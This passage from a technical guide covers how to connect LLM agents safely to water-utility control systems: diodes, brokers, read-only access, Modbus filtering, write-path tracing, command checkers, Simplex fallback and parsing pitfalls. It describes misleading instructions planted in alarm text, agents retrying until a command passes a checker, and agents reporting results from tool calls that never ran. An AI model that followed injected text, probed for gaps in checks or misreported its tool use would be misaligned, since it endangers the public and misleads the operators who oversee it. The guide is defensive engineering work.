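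Delay and detail are about the same as with a diode, but the replica can acknowledge records and the historian can resend any that go missing. The upkeep is updating the firewall and reviewing its rules. This is probably the best starting point for a small utility that can't afford a diode. Pushing data out costs little more than letting the agent's server connect inwards, and it removes the most obvious route to the PLC.

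### A broker in the buffer network

When the agent needs data that the replica doesn't hold, such as second-by-second pressure readings from the last hour, it can ask a broker, which is a program in the buffer network. The broker queries the plant with its own login and returns the readings, so the agent never connects to the plant or sees the login.

The broker should accept a few fixed requests, such as "pressure at V-1 between two times", and refuse everything else. If it forwards whatever the agent sends, the agent can still write to the controllers through the broker.

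Du and colleagues recommend a dedicated gateway for their facility, which runs on EPICS, a control system common in large physics laboratories. The gateway makes a named set of values readable and allows writing only to the few channels that a task requires. A telemetry agent would have no writable channels. Because the gateway is a separate machine, the restriction holds even if someone changes the agent's code or the agent opens its own connection. The gateway can also log the agent's requests and limit their rate. Du and colleagues base this advice on experience and report no test in which an agent tried to get around the gateway.

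A broker gives the agent telemetry in full detail within seconds, but it keeps a live route into the plant open. An error in the broker or an overly broad request definition can turn that route into a write path, so NCSC insists on regular updates and modern authentication for brokers. A broker probably needs the most upkeep of the measures here, because the utility has to maintain a program that answers outside requests all day.

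### Read-only accounts

If the agent must connect directly to a plant system, the next safeguard is a read-only account, which only some protocols support.

Plain Modbus can't limit an agent to reading. The protocol has no login, so the PLC can't grant one machine fewer rights than another. Any machine that can request the level from transmitter LT-201 can also try to change the level at which pump P-1 starts. Modbus Security, a newer version, adds encryption and certificates that identify each machine. The NCSC advises plants to move to it, but many older controllers can't support it.

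OPC UA gives finer control. Each value on an OPC UA server is a node, and the server can hold separate access rights for each node and user. When a client tries to write to a node, the server checks the logged-in user's rights to it. At the example station, the agent's account could read the tank level, the state of P-1 and both setpoints, but not change them. Clients can also trigger actions on the server, called methods, which need their own restrictions.

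These rights only help if someone sets them. An engineer in a hurry may give every user full access to every node, or a software update may restore the default settings. New tags may start with broader rights than the old ones. The agent may also find a second login on the same machine, and any login that grants more access than the task needs is a hazard.

A read-only account adds almost no delay, loses no detail and costs little. It is a sensible addition to every other measure, including the replica, where it prevents an agent from mistakenly altering the plant's historical data.

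### Filtering protocol functions

A filter inspects each message on its way to the controller and passes only reads. For Modbus, it has to check the message's function code, a number that specifies the operation. An ordinary firewall rule can't separate reads from writes, because it checks only addresses and port numbers, and Modbus uses the same port for both.

| Modbus function code | Operation | For a telemetry agent |
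|---|---|---|
| 1, 2 | Read coils or discrete inputs | Pass |
| 3, 4 | Read holding or input registers | Pass |
| 5, 15 | Write one or several coils | Refuse |
| 6, 16 | Write one or several registers | Refuse |
| 23 | Read and write registers in one message | Refuse |
| Any other | Varies by device | Refuse |

The last two rows show why the filter should list what it permits instead of what it forbids. A filter that blocked only codes 5, 6, 15 and 16 would let through code 23, which includes a write.

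If the agent and the server encrypt their messages, the filter must decrypt them to inspect them. NCSC points out that the filtering device must then be highly trusted, because anyone who takes it over can read the traffic. Access rights on the server are usually a simpler solution for OPC UA, but with older Modbus equipment a filter may be the only way to block writes without removing the connection.

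A filter adds milliseconds of delay and keeps all the detail in the telemetry. It needs more upkeep as the number of protocols on site grows, especially if suppliers have added their own functions. It is the weakest of these measures because the agent's messages still have a route to the controller, and if the filter misreads a single message, a command can get through. NSA recommends write protection on Siemens controllers, which gives the controller a chance to reject a command that the filter missed.

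All of these measures depend on the agent being outside the control system. Food Engineering's *Control AI Access in the OT Environment* reports that suppliers are now embedding AI in SCADA products. In the article, Scott Reynolds, a past president of the International Society of Automation, argues that network rules can block embedded AI from communicating outside its zone. That keeps the plant's data from leaving, but the AI may still share a server with the software that commands P-1. A utility that buys such a product needs to ask the supplier how to remove the AI's write access and whether the plant can run with the feature switched off.

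### Reads that change something

A read-only connection can still disturb a controller. Small PLCs often accept only a few connections at once, so an agent that keeps several open may lock out the SCADA server. Frequent requests can also slow the network. Reading 200 Modbus registers one at a time over a serial line at 9,600 bits a second takes about 3.4 seconds, not counting the pauses between messages. Reading them in two blocks takes about half a second. Agents running in a tool loop tend to request tags one at a time, which can delay the polls that operators depend on.

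On some devices, reading a value also clears it. Suppose P-1 stops because its supply well is empty, and the controller sets a fault flag that stays on until a client reads it. If the agent reads the flag first, the flag is already off when the SCADA server next polls the controller, and the operator never sees the fault. If the flag also prevents P-1 from restarting, the agent's read could allow the pump to start dry. Engineers should look for such flags in the controller's manual and program before they connect any new client.

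A replica avoids both problems. The SCADA server polls the PLC exactly as before, no matter how often the agent queries the replica. This is a good reason to build one even at a plant where nobody worries about attacks.

### Misleading text in the telemetry

A data diode doesn't protect against misleading text, because the text travels outwards with the readings. An alarm message containing an instruction to start P-1 reaches the agent intact. The agent can't act on it directly because it has no route back to the plant, but it may still write a bad recommendation.

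The simplest defence is to send less text. The plant can send only the alarm's number, and the agent's program can look up the meaning in a list that an engineer has reviewed. The agent then always reads alarm 117 as "Tank level below 25%", no matter what someone typed into the SCADA system. Tag descriptions can come from a reviewed list too. NCSC advises checking at each boundary that data has the expected structure and values. This check would reject a sentence in a field that should contain a level between 0 and 100. NCSC also advises decoding any encoded field to check its contents.

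Operator notes are harder to handle because they can contain useful knowledge, like the written lessons in the air-handling study. Removing them all would make the agent safer but less useful. A reasonable compromise is for an engineer to review the lasting lessons and add them to the plant description. Recent notes can go to the agent through a separate tool that attaches the author and date, with a warning in the prompt that notes are evidence, not instructions. The model may not always follow that warning, so the utility should still assume that a note can mislead the agent.

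### Write paths that lead through other systems

An agent without a connection to the PLC still produces output, and other programs may act on it. These indirect routes to the PLC are easy to miss because each looks like ordinary office work.

A utility might ask the agent to suggest alarm thresholds that produce fewer false alarms. Suppose the agent proposes lowering the tank's low-level alarm from 25% to 15%, and a script loads the new limit. With P-1 off, the tank takes 42 minutes to empty from 25% but only 25 minutes from 15%, so the operator loses 17 minutes of warning even though loading the limit didn't operate any pump. If the alarm also starts a standby pump, that pump will start later too.

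Some utilities use an optimiser to schedule pumps from forecast demand and electricity prices. If the agent forecasts a demand of 20 L/s and the town draws 30 L/s, the optimiser runs P-1 for 8 hours a day instead of 12. The tank then loses an average of 36 m³ an hour, so a full tank would empty in a little over eight hours unless the PLC still started the pump when the water fell to a set level.

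An agent that can file work orders may have an indirect route to the controllers. Suppose it files a request to inspect the bearing on pump P-1. In some maintenance systems, an open request marks the equipment as out of service, and a script passes that status to SCADA, which then prevents the pump from starting.

The agent may save its results in a database that other programs also use. If one of those programs uses a "recommended level" column as a setpoint, the agent can affect when pump P-1 starts.

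Other agents may also read the diagnostic agent's reports. If a scheduling agent with broader rights does, a misleading alarm message can reach it inside an ordinary summary.

### Tracing every consumer of the agent's output

An engineer can find these routes by drawing a graph. Every program, file, table and person is a point, and an arrow runs from A to B if B acts on something that A produces. The agent has a write path if any chain of arrows leads from it to a controller. Each such chain needs to be cut unless it passes through a person who reviews and decides on the specific command.

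1. List everything the agent can write to, including places it has never used. Permissions matter more than habits.
2. For each place, find out who and what reads it. Scheduled jobs, database permissions, access logs and message subscriptions give better answers than the network diagram. NCSC gives the example of an unsecured radio link that is part of the network's edge but may appear on no diagram.
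3. Follow each reader's own output in the same way until the chain ends at a person, an unused file or a controller.
4. Start again from the other end. List every machine that can write to the PLC, then everything that each of those machines reads.
5. Cut each chain that has no human review, and repeat the exercise whenever someone adds a reader or the agent gains a new tool.

Suppose the agent at the example station reads a replica behind a data diode. It publishes diagnoses on a web page, forecasts demand, files repair tickets and suggests alarm limits. Each of these four outputs starts its own chain of effects.

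| Output | What happens to it | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis page | The operator reads it and decides what to do in SCADA | None to the link |
| Demand forecast in a shared table | The optimiser reads it and changes P-1's starting level | The optimiser uses its own statistical forecast |
| Repair ticket for P-1 | A script marks P-1 as out of service and the PLC blocks it | The ticket remains a draft until a planner issues it |
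| Alarm limits in a spreadsheet | A monthly script loads them into the PLC | An engineer reviews and enters each limit |

Three of the four outputs reach the PLC without anyone reviewing a command, even though the diode works. The optimiser and the scripts carry the agent's output back into the plant over other connections. A utility that buys a diode but skips the trace may spend a lot of money closing the known route and leave the others open.

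The engineer finds a fifth chain by working backwards from the PLC. Every night, the SCADA server loads a file of setpoints from a folder on the office file server. This chain was not on the forward list because the agent has never saved anything in that folder, but the agent's account has permission to write to the whole server. The engineer removes that permission and gives the agent a folder that no other program reads. The only chain left from the agent to P-1 runs through the operator who reads the diagnosis page.

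## What must check a command that an agent proposes?

An operator who accepts an agent's recommendation can type the command into SCADA by hand. A utility may prefer to send the approved command straight to the PLC, which avoids typing errors but gives the agent a write path. This should be the agent's only write path and should run through a command checker. The checker is deterministic software, independent of the agent, that accepts or refuses each proposed command. It holds the login that can write to the PLC, and the agent can only submit proposals.

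The checker should run twice. The first run, before the operator sees the proposal, saves the operator from reviewing commands that the rules forbid. The second run comes just before the write, because the plant may have changed while the operator was deciding.

### One speed change, check by check

Joo and Kim built a checker of this kind for their air-handling plant and used the same code in every run. The checks below follow theirs and add a check of the plant's state.

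Suppose pump P-1 has a variable-speed drive. It delivers 60 L/s at full speed, 47 L/s at 90% and 30 L/s at 80%. The 30 L/s flow just matches the town's demand. Below about 72%, the pump can't lift water to the tank at all. The agent has detected vibration that grows with speed and is trying to slow the pump until a technician can look at the bearing. At 13:45, an operator approved a first change, from 100% to 95%. At 14:00, the agent proposes lowering the speed to 90%.

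| Check | Limit for this task | This proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tag | P-1's speed setpoint only | P-1's speed setpoint | Pass |
| Permitted range | 80% to 100% | 90% | Pass |
| Recent human write | None in the last 30 minutes | Last one at 11:20 | Pass |
| Step size | At most 5 points | 5 points | Pass |
| Hourly change | At most 10 points | 5 at 13:45 and 5 now | Pass |
| Cumulative change | At most 15 points in the task | 10 points | Pass |
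| Waiting time | At least 10 minutes | 15 minutes | Pass |
| Plant state | Tank at 40% to 85%, V-1 open, readings under a minute old | 70%, open, 20 seconds old | Pass |

The checker must read the pump's current speed from the PLC, not from the agent's proposal. If the proposal wrongly gave the current speed as 92%, a 5-point change would appear to be a 2-point one.

The check for a recent human write protects operators' decisions, since the reasons for them may not appear in the data. For example, an operator might have raised the pump speed because the fire brigade called. A human write is a change that someone made directly, not the approval of an agent's proposal. Some of these changes are made at a panel beside the pump and never reach the SCADA log. The checker can still detect them by comparing the setpoint in the PLC with the last value the checker wrote.

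The step limit stops a single large mistake, such as 9% instead of 90%, even if someone has set the range too wide. The hourly and cumulative limits stop a series of small changes. If the agent proposes 85% at 14:12, the step and the waiting time are acceptable, but the change would bring the hourly total to 15 points, so the checker refuses it until 14:45. A later request for 80% would bring the cumulative total to 20 points, and the checker would refuse it however long the agent waited. An engineer would have to open a new task.

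If the checker can't complete a check, for instance because the level reading is five minutes old, it should fail closed, meaning it refuses the command. It should also handle one command at a time, because two proposals that arrive together could both pass the hourly limit before the checker has counted either. Du and colleagues recommend a similar guard for scientific instruments, which marks a device as busy and rejects further commands until it is free. They also want an agent to have exclusive control of the device while it acts, with an operator able to override the agent immediately.

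The 90% proposal passes, so the checker writes the value to the PLC and reads it back. A matching value shows only that the PLC received it, so the checker should also confirm that the pump slowed down by looking for the flow to fall from about 54 to 47 L/s. It then records the proposal, the result of each check, the value before and after, and the approval. It records refusals in the same way.

### Fourteen live runs at the air-handling plant

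Joo and Kim gave agents write access to the real plant through their checker. In eight runs, the agent had to raise the dew point of the air leaving the test chamber into a band from −24 °C to −21 °C. The checker let it change only the air handler's humidity setpoint, between 3% and 7%. In six runs, the agent had to warm the chamber by 0.6 °C using only the supply-air temperature setpoint, between 15 °C and 21 °C.

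| Reason for refusal | Commands |
|---|---|
| Setpoint not allowed in this run | 15 |
| Cumulative limit exceeded | 9 |
| Step limit exceeded | 1 |
| Total refused, out of 61 | 25 |

The agent's error rate of 25 commands in 61 reflects the conditions of this test and should not be taken as typical of LLM agents. Joo and Kim told the agent its goal but not which setpoint it could change or what the limits were, so it could learn them only from refusals. Eleven of the 15 forbidden requests were for the chilled-water setpoint, which the plant description in the agent's prompt advised adjusting together with the supply-air setpoint. These requests were reasonable engineering but went beyond the agent's permission. An agent that knew its limits would probably trigger fewer refusals, though a harder task or misleading data might lead to more.

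The agents reached the target band in 12 of the 14 runs. They reached it in all eight dew-point runs, 15 to 21 minutes after the first accepted command. Both failures were in temperature runs that started with the chamber unusually warm after other people's experiments. In one of them, the agent issued no command for three hours.

These runs tested only part of the checker. Nobody else wrote to the plant during them, so the check for a recent human write was never triggered. The checker also never refused a command for breaking the range, hourly or waiting-time limits. These checks are therefore unproven, and a utility would have to test each one with a command that should fail it.

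### Taking control away from the agent

A command checker evaluates one command at a time and does nothing between commands. If the tank starts to drain an hour after an acceptable speed change, the checker will not detect it. The Simplex architecture, a decades-old design for control systems, provides monitoring between commands.

Simplex pairs a capable but unverified controller with a simple one that engineers trust. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes the other parts: a monitor that detects approaching violations of safety limits and a switch that selects which controller's output reaches the plant. In the paper's example, a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground, the trusted controller performs a fixed manoeuvre, rolling the aircraft and then pulling up. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems*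 (2017), engineers certify the switching logic and the trusted controller in advance, and the unverified controller does not need certification.

Simplex suits LLMs because nobody can verify how an LLM will respond to every possible input. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) applies Simplex to physical systems whose main controller relies on machine learning. It limits that controller's authority to the conditions under which the safety argument still holds, rather than trying to make the controller fully verifiable.

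At the example station, the PLC's ordinary start-and-stop program, which runs P-1 at full speed, can serve as the trusted controller. The monitor has to switch to it early enough to keep the tank above its minimum level, say 25%. With no inflow, the level falls by 0.6 points a minute, so if the standby pump takes up to 5 minutes to start, the tank can lose 3 points after the switch. LT-201 may also read 2 points too high. The monitor should therefore cancel the agent's speed setting and return control to the PLC when LT-201 reads 30%.

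Simplex works only if the trusted controller is safe in the current situation. When the level reading from LT-201 freezes at 75%, the PLC's own program overflows the tank, so returning control to it doesn't help. The monitor would need a second level measurement and a different fallback, such as stopping the pump and calling an operator.

### Simulating a command before executing it

Fixed limits don't predict what a command will do. *OperAItor* (Vyas and Mercangöz, 2026) gives an example from a simulated chemical plant. A drum that collects condensed liquid was leaking, and the agent lowered the drum's level setpoint to a value within the permitted range. To reach that value, the level controller drew more liquid out of the leaking drum, and the plant's protective shutdown came after about 23 minutes, compared with about 46 without any agent.

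Simulating the command before executing it could have caught this. The usual tool is a digital twin, a model of the plant that starts from its current state and calculates what happens next. When Vyas and Mercangöz used a digital twin to simulate the 30 minutes after each proposed command, the system instead reduced the plant's feed and adjusted a temperature setpoint, and the drum kept enough liquid until the leak ended.

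One study compared five ways of checking an agent's commands across 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, 18 of the 20 ended in a plant stop. The rules in the table are the first four ADMITBench gates, which cover records, evidence, hazards and permissions.

| Check on the agent's commands | GPT-5 nano, repeated decisions | GPT-5 nano | Qwen3 8B | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
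| Valid format and range only | 9 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 13 |
| Review by a second LLM call | 11 | 6 | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Digital twin | 5 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 12 |
| Rules | 5 | 5 | 8 | 7 | 7 |
| Rules and simulation | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 9 |

The numbers are plant stops out of 20, so lower is better. In the first column, the agent could decide again every five minutes during a fault, while in the others it acted mainly when a fault first appeared. No check was best in every column. The rules helped the weakest model most, but they also changed how it had to present its proposals, which may explain part of the gain. Review by a second LLM call increased the number of stops in two columns, which is a good reason not to use it as the only check.

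Each combination ran only once per scenario, so differences of one or two stops may be due to chance. All four models are small by current standards. The digital twin had an unrealistic advantage, because it was an exact copy of the simulated plant, and the simulation paused while the agent and the checks ran. For GPT-5 nano, a decision in the second column took 28 seconds on average with the rules and 118 seconds with the digital twin. The longer delay would matter little for the example tank, whose level changes by 1.2 points in that time.

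A real utility's model will be less accurate. Suppose the checker simulates P-1 at 85% speed, where it delivers 39 L/s, and assumes the usual demand of 30 L/s. From a starting level of 50%, it predicts 82% after three hours. If the town is actually drawing 45 L/s on a hot evening, the level will fall to 28%. The checker should therefore repeat the simulation with the highest plausible demand and refuse the command if either result is unacceptable.

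### A simulation study on water-treatment data

*Neuro-Agentic Control* (Gopali, Chhetri and colleagues, 2026) is the published study whose setting is closest to a waterworks. It used recordings from Secure Water Treatment (SWaT), an experimental treatment plant for security research. The target was the level in one tank, with a critical limit of 1,000 mm. In 15 trials, the researchers imitated attacks by adding artificial rises of 80 to 150 mm to the recorded data.

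The system first forecasts the tank level 24 time steps ahead with TimesFM, a forecasting model from Google. If the forecast exceeds the limit, an LLM (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) proposes three ways to drain the tank, each with a rate and a duration. Ordinary code discards proposals that would add water, drain more than 60 mm a step, or last fewer than 5 or more than 50 steps. The system then adjusts the forecast for each remaining proposal:

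Adjusted level at step *t* = forecast level + rate × min(*t* + 1, duration)

The rate is negative for a drain, and step numbering starts at zero. If the forecast is a constant 1,020 mm and the proposal is to drain 40 mm a step for 10 steps, the adjusted level is 980 mm at the first step and 620 mm after the tenth. The system picks the proposal with the lowest peak level, or does nothing if none improves on the original forecast.

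The forecast exceeded the 1,000 mm limit in eight trials, and the chosen drain brought it below the limit in five. Gopali and colleagues compare these five successes with four for an older type of forecasting network (LSTM) and two for another (TCN). But the LSTM had forecast only four breaches and avoided all of them, so the comparison doesn't show that the new system is safer.

More seriously, the calculation can't reveal a bad drain command, because it subtracts the proposed amount from the forecast. Every drain therefore appears to work, even if the valve is stuck. The proposal doesn't name a valve or pump, so a checker couldn't compare it with a list of permitted tags. The dataset has about one reading a second, so if each step is one reading, the forecast covers only about 24 seconds. A drain in the prompt's "emergency" range of 40 to 60 mm a step would then empty a metre of water in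 about 17 to 25 seconds.

It is also unclear how many dangerous proposals the system caught. Gopali and colleagues write that the LLM sometimes proposed adding water and that the simulation blocked it. But the "Hallucination Rejected" column in their results table reads "False" for all 15 trials, and the text uses a different name for that column. No valve moved in any trial. The study shows how to connect an LLM to a forecasting model, but it is weak evidence that the combination could protect a tank. A simple water balance with measured inflow and outflow would be a better test of a command for P-1.

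### Can an agent keep trying until a command passes?

In many designs, the agent receives the reason for a refusal and can try again. In Vyas and Mercangöz's system, the agent can make up to four proposals for each decision. *From Detection to Action* (2026) describes a similar design, in which one component simulates the proposed actions and another checks the results, mainly with fixed rules. If no safe plan emerges within the time allowed, the safety system takes over.

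An agent with enough attempts may eventually find a command that passes the check, whether or not it is safe. This is a serious problem when the check involves chance. Suppose an LLM reviewer wrongly approves a harmful command 5% of the time. Over four independent attempts, the chance of at least one wrong approval is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. An agent that rewrites its justification after each refusal might succeed more often.

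A deterministic checker returns the same result every time the agent proposes the same command, as long as the plant hasn't changed. But by trying different commands, the agent can still find a harmful one that the checker's limits fail to exclude. Engineers should therefore set the limits on the assumption that the agent will eventually propose every command within them.

Retries were useful in the published tests. One night at the air-handling plant, the checker refused the agent's attempt to change the drying rotor's setpoint. Ten seconds later the agent raised the permitted humidity setpoint to 6% and left it there until the run ended. In the first column of the table above, the digital twin accepted the agent's first proposal in only 3% of decisions, yet the plant stopped in five scenarios instead of nine.

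In these cases the agent was trying to do its job. There is less evidence about deliberately bad proposals. In a separate test, Vyas and Mercangöz submitted prepared proposals of this kind, such as one to bypass a protective function, and the gates blocked them in 12 of 20 cases. They don't present this as an estimate of how safe the gates are, but it shows that a utility should try to get bad commands past its own checker before relying on it.

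A limit on attempts also helps. Joo and Kim's test program ended a run after five refusals in a row. This happened once, when an agent kept asking for changes after using up its cumulative limit. Attempts should be counted for each task and piece of equipment, so that the agent can't reset the count by starting a new conversation. The operator should see the refused attempts next to the one that passed, because a request for 90% speed looks different if the agent has just asked for 60%, 70% and 75%.

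### Checking a whole plan at the Advanced Light Source

Some tasks need many commands in a fixed order, and a person can judge these better together than one at a time. *Osprey* (Hellert, Montenegro and Sulc, 2025) describes software that lets a person review commands together in the control room of the Advanced Light Source, a US particle accelerator that produces X-rays for more than 40 experimental stations.

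Osprey first selects the tools relevant to a request. An LLM then writes a complete plan, with the inputs and outputs of each step, before any tool runs. In planning mode, the operator can approve, edit or reject individual steps. Every step that controls the machine needs approval, but analyses that only read data run without it. Osprey saves its state while it waits, so it can resume from the same point.

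Hellert and colleagues demonstrate this with one experiment. An operator asked the agent to move a set of magnetic devices from their widest gap to their narrowest and back while measuring the beam size. The agent had to find the right control points among more than 10,000, look up the range of gaps used over the previous three days, and write a measurement script. The script stepped through 30 positions in each direction and waited 5 seconds at each. The experiment worked. An expert would normally need a couple of hours to prepare it.

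One approval of such a script covers about 60 setpoint changes per device. A person can judge whether the procedure makes sense but is unlikely to verify every value, so a checker on the write path still needs to test each value as the script sends it. Hellert and colleagues mention safe operating boundaries that prevent unauthorised changes but do not report the number of refused commands.

The pause for approval also makes the second run of the checks more important. If the agent draws up a plan with the tank at 70% and P-1 at full speed, and approval takes half an hour, the level will have risen to 88% and a plan that keeps the pump running may no longer be acceptable. Osprey's users can change the approval settings with a short command during a session. This suits a research laboratory, but at a waterworks only an authorised engineer should be able to change them, and only from outside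 the agent's interface.

### Harmful commands that pass every check

Two commands that are each permitted can do harm together. Suppose the checker allows P-1 to run at 80% and V-1 to be as little as half open. With P-1 at 80% and V-1 fully open, inflow matches demand. If half-closing V-1 then cuts the inflow to 20 L/s, the tank loses 10 L/s, or 12 percentage points an hour, and falls from 50% to 25% in about two hours. The checker therefore needs a rule about the result, such as a minimum inflow, as well as a range for each setpoint.

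Harm can also build up over a long series of commands. In one of Vyas and Mercangöz's scenarios, a hydrogen vent gradually lost capacity. An agent without a validator responded by repeatedly changing the feed rate and the pressure setpoint, and the plant stopped after about 237 minutes, by which time the original fault had ended. A 30-minute simulation of each command could miss a problem that takes hours to develop.

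A wrong sensor reading can mislead the checker as easily as the agent. With LT-201 frozen at 75%, the plant-state check in the worked example passes at any real level, including 93%. The checker can catch this by comparing the change in level with the flow meter readings. If the two disagree, it should treat the level as unknown and refuse the command. A separate high-level switch in the tank would be better, because it doesn't share LT-201's faults.

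A limit can also be unsafe because it was set for a different operating mode. The minimum pump speed of 80% suits a demand of 30 L/s. If firefighters open hydrants and demand rises to 60 L/s, the same speed drains the tank by 36 percentage points an hour. Engineers should write separate limits for normal supply, firefighting, maintenance and any other mode that changes what is safe. The checker should determine the mode from measurements or a switch that staff control, never from the agent's description.

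### Final limits in the PLC and in hardware

The checker is a program on a server, and it can crash, contain a bug or lose its settings in an update. Operators and older scripts may also write to the PLC without going through it. Du and colleagues want the device's firmware or control library to enforce physical limits. Where those don't, they want the limits in the code of the tool that the agent calls. At a pumping station, the limits would go in the PLC, which can apply them in every cycle to every command, whoever sent it.

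The PLC's limits should be slightly wider than the checker's. If the checker allows 80% to 100% and the PLC allows 75% to 100%, the checker should refuse any proposal that the PLC would refuse. A command for 70% that reaches the PLC is then a sign that the checker has failed or been bypassed, and it should trigger an alarm. Some PLC programs silently replace a value that is too low with the lowest permitted one. The checker's read-back would reveal this by finding 75% instead of the expected 70%.

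The PLC can also fail, or someone can reprogram it, so a limit that must hold even when the PLC is compromised has to be enforced outside it. *S3A* (2012), a version of Simplex designed for security, puts the trusted controller and the switching logic on a separate chip from the complex controller. It justifies this partly by citing Stuxnet, malware that reprogrammed PLCs, which shows that an attacker can compromise even a trusted controller.

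At the example station, slow gearing on V-1 and the float switch in P-1's motor circuit would be limits of this kind. The pump's drive can also have its own minimum speed, protected by a password or a physical switch that the PLC can't override. These limits don't test whether slowing the pump is a good idea, but they keep working when the agent, the checker and the PLC are all wrong.

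## How can a syntax error cause an unintended command?

An LLM produces text, so a program must convert that text into a tag, an action and a value before a command checker can compare the value with its limits. A mistake in this conversion can change the command before the checker applies any limit. The text is often JSON, a format that writes data as named fields, such as `{"tag": "P-1.speed", "value": 90}`.

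The program may reject a malformed message, repair it into something else, or accept it with a meaning the agent did not intend. Only rejection is safe, and only if somebody finds out about it. If the tank is 12 minutes from overflowing and the program rejects a badly written command to stop P-1, the pump keeps running. The program should therefore raise an alarm for the operator when it rejects a command, as well as logging it.

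### Malformed commands at the example station

In much of Europe, 4,5 means four and a half. Suppose the agent proposes raising P-1's starting level by "4,5" percentage points, from 40% to 44.5%. Python's standard number conversion raises an error on this text. JavaScript's `parseFloat` function stops at the comma and returns 4. A program that deletes commas to handle numbers like 1,000 returns 45 and sets the starting level to 85%. A check that only requires the starting level to be below the stopping level of 90% would accept this. P-1 would then start about every 17 minutes instead of every two and a half hours, which wears out the motor.

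Many programming languages treat any non-empty text as true, so if the agent puts quotation marks around the value and writes `"run": "false"`, a careless conversion turns "false" into true. If an operator approves stopping pump P-1, the program then writes "run" and the pump keeps running. Reading the value back doesn't reveal the error if the program compares it with its own converted value, because both are true. The program has to compare it with the command that the operator approved.

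Default values are dangerous when they replace missing fields in a write command. Suppose V-1's drive accepts a closing time, and the agent requests 60 seconds, which keeps the surge near 0.8 bar. The agent calls the field `closing_time`, but the program expects `closing_time_s`. A lenient program ignores the unknown field and sets the missing one to zero, so the valve closes at full speed, in 3 seconds, and the surge reaches about 12 bar. Gurram (2026), in *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, found similar naming errors with simulated calendar tools. Agents wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`, because the prompt did not list the exact field names. Listing them is an easy way to make this error less common.

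A message can also be cut off, because an LLM stops when it reaches its output limit, even in the middle of a number. A request for 90% speed might end as `{"tag": "P-1.speed", "value": 9`. A strict parser rejects this because the closing brace is missing. A repair library adds the brace and produces a valid request for 9%. The checker's range limit would catch 9%. But if a plan to stop P-1 and then start the standby pump were cut off after the first step, the checker would not catch it, and both pumps would be off. The program should execute nothing until it has the whole message, and a plan should state how many steps it contains.

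An accidental error in a request can easily get a write past a filter that tells reads from writes by matching words. For example, a request might contain the same field twice, `{"action": "read", "action": "write"}`, followed by a tag and a value. The filter finds the word "read" and passes the request. Many JSON parsers keep only the last of two duplicate fields, so the program behind the filter may perform a write. A better filter parses the request once, rejects duplicate fields, and uses the parsed action to decide whether to pass the request. It then sends on a new message built from the parsed fields, so that the next program can't interpret the original text differently.

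The system in *AOI* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) depends less on such sorting. It diagnoses and repairs cloud software, using separate components for reading and writing. The first can run only read commands. The second makes changes and accepts only commands that match one of 47 listed patterns.

### Empty results and calls that never ran

Errors when reading data can also lead to a bad command. Suppose the agent asks for active alarms, but its database login has expired. The tool catches the error and returns an empty list, as it does when there are no alarms. The agent reports "no alarms" and proposes slowing P-1 while the low-level alarm is active. A misspelled tag, such as LT201 for LT-201, can have the same effect, because many databases return no rows for a name they don't contain.

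The tool should return its status separately from the data, so that "Query failed, login expired" is not mistaken for evidence that the plant is normal, such as "Query complete, 140 points checked, no active alarms, newest record 20 seconds old." The command checker should also query the alarms itself and refuse the command if that query fails.

Sometimes an agent reports a result from a tool that never ran. In Gurram's tests, models often wrote a tool call and a final answer in the same reply. The program around the model accepted the answer and ended the task without running the call, so the answer contained a result the model had predicted. This happened in 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool. By a conservative count, agents reported results without running any tool in 0% to 42.5% of runs, depending on the model.

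The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, and much of the fault lay with the program. Qwen2.5-14B issued tool calls in 61% of runs with this program, but in 93.5% with its built-in tool-call format. A utility can avoid the problem by rejecting any reply that contains both a call and a final answer.

When a tool reports an error, the wording of the message affects what the agent does next. *MCP Error Messages Written for Developers Hurt the Most Capable Agents Most* (2026) covers tools offered through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way to connect LLMs to other software. When a server refused a call because the agent had sent too many, agents recovered in 6% of cases if the message contained only an instruction to wait, and in 88% if it also named the call to repeat. Repeating the call is appropriate after a failed read, but after a failed write it could operate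 the pump twice if the first command took effect despite the error.

### Retries and duplicate commands

A timeout means no reply arrived in time, so the sender can't tell whether the command or only the reply was lost. *CRITICTOOL* (2025), a benchmark of how LLMs handle tool errors, warns that connection timeouts may lead an assistant to retry failed calls endlessly.

Some controllers use a toggle command, which starts a stopped pump and stops a running one. Suppose P-1 is off and in manual mode, with the tank at 22.5%. The agent sends an approved toggle and the pump starts, but the reply gets lost. Ten seconds later the program sends the toggle again, and the pump stops. This time the reply arrives and confirms that the command succeeded, so the agent reports that P-1 is running. The tank is empty 37 minutes later.

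Relative changes have a similar problem when they are repeated, which can happen without a network fault. Hofmann and colleagues found three cases of repeated execution in a test of 250 commands. They suspect that the models misread the first result. In one case, Qwen3:32B had to increase the motor speed by 20 and write "Done" in a text field, and it did both twice. The second write left the text unchanged, but the speed rose by 40 instead of 20.

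Commands should therefore state the intended end state, such as "P-1 on" or "P-1 speed 90%". This also avoids the need for a minus sign, whose loss caused nine of the errors in the same test. If P-1 is running at 95% and "change by −5" loses its sign, the pump speeds up to 100% instead of slowing to 90%.

Each command also needs a unique identifier. The program around the model creates it once, when the operator approves the command, and uses it for every retry. The checker records the identifier before it writes to the PLC. If the same identifier arrives again, the checker returns the stored result without writing to the PLC. If the checker crashed between recording the identifier and confirming the write, it should mark the result as unknown, read the PLC's current value and prompt the operator for a decision. The identifier stays in the checker because a plain Modbus write has no field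 for it.

An expiry time also protects against delayed messages. Suppose an operator approves 90% speed at 14:00, but the message is stuck in a queue. At 14:10 the fire brigade calls, and the operator sets P-1 to 100% by hand. The old message reaches the checker at 14:12. It specifies an end state and has a new identifier, so neither of those measures stops it. The check for a recent human write would refuse it, and so would a one-minute expiry time.

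### Constrained decoding and strict validation

An LLM writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of one. At each step it assigns a probability to every possible token. Constrained decoding blocks the tokens that would break a schema, the agreed names and types of the fields. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the rule, which in simpler notation is:

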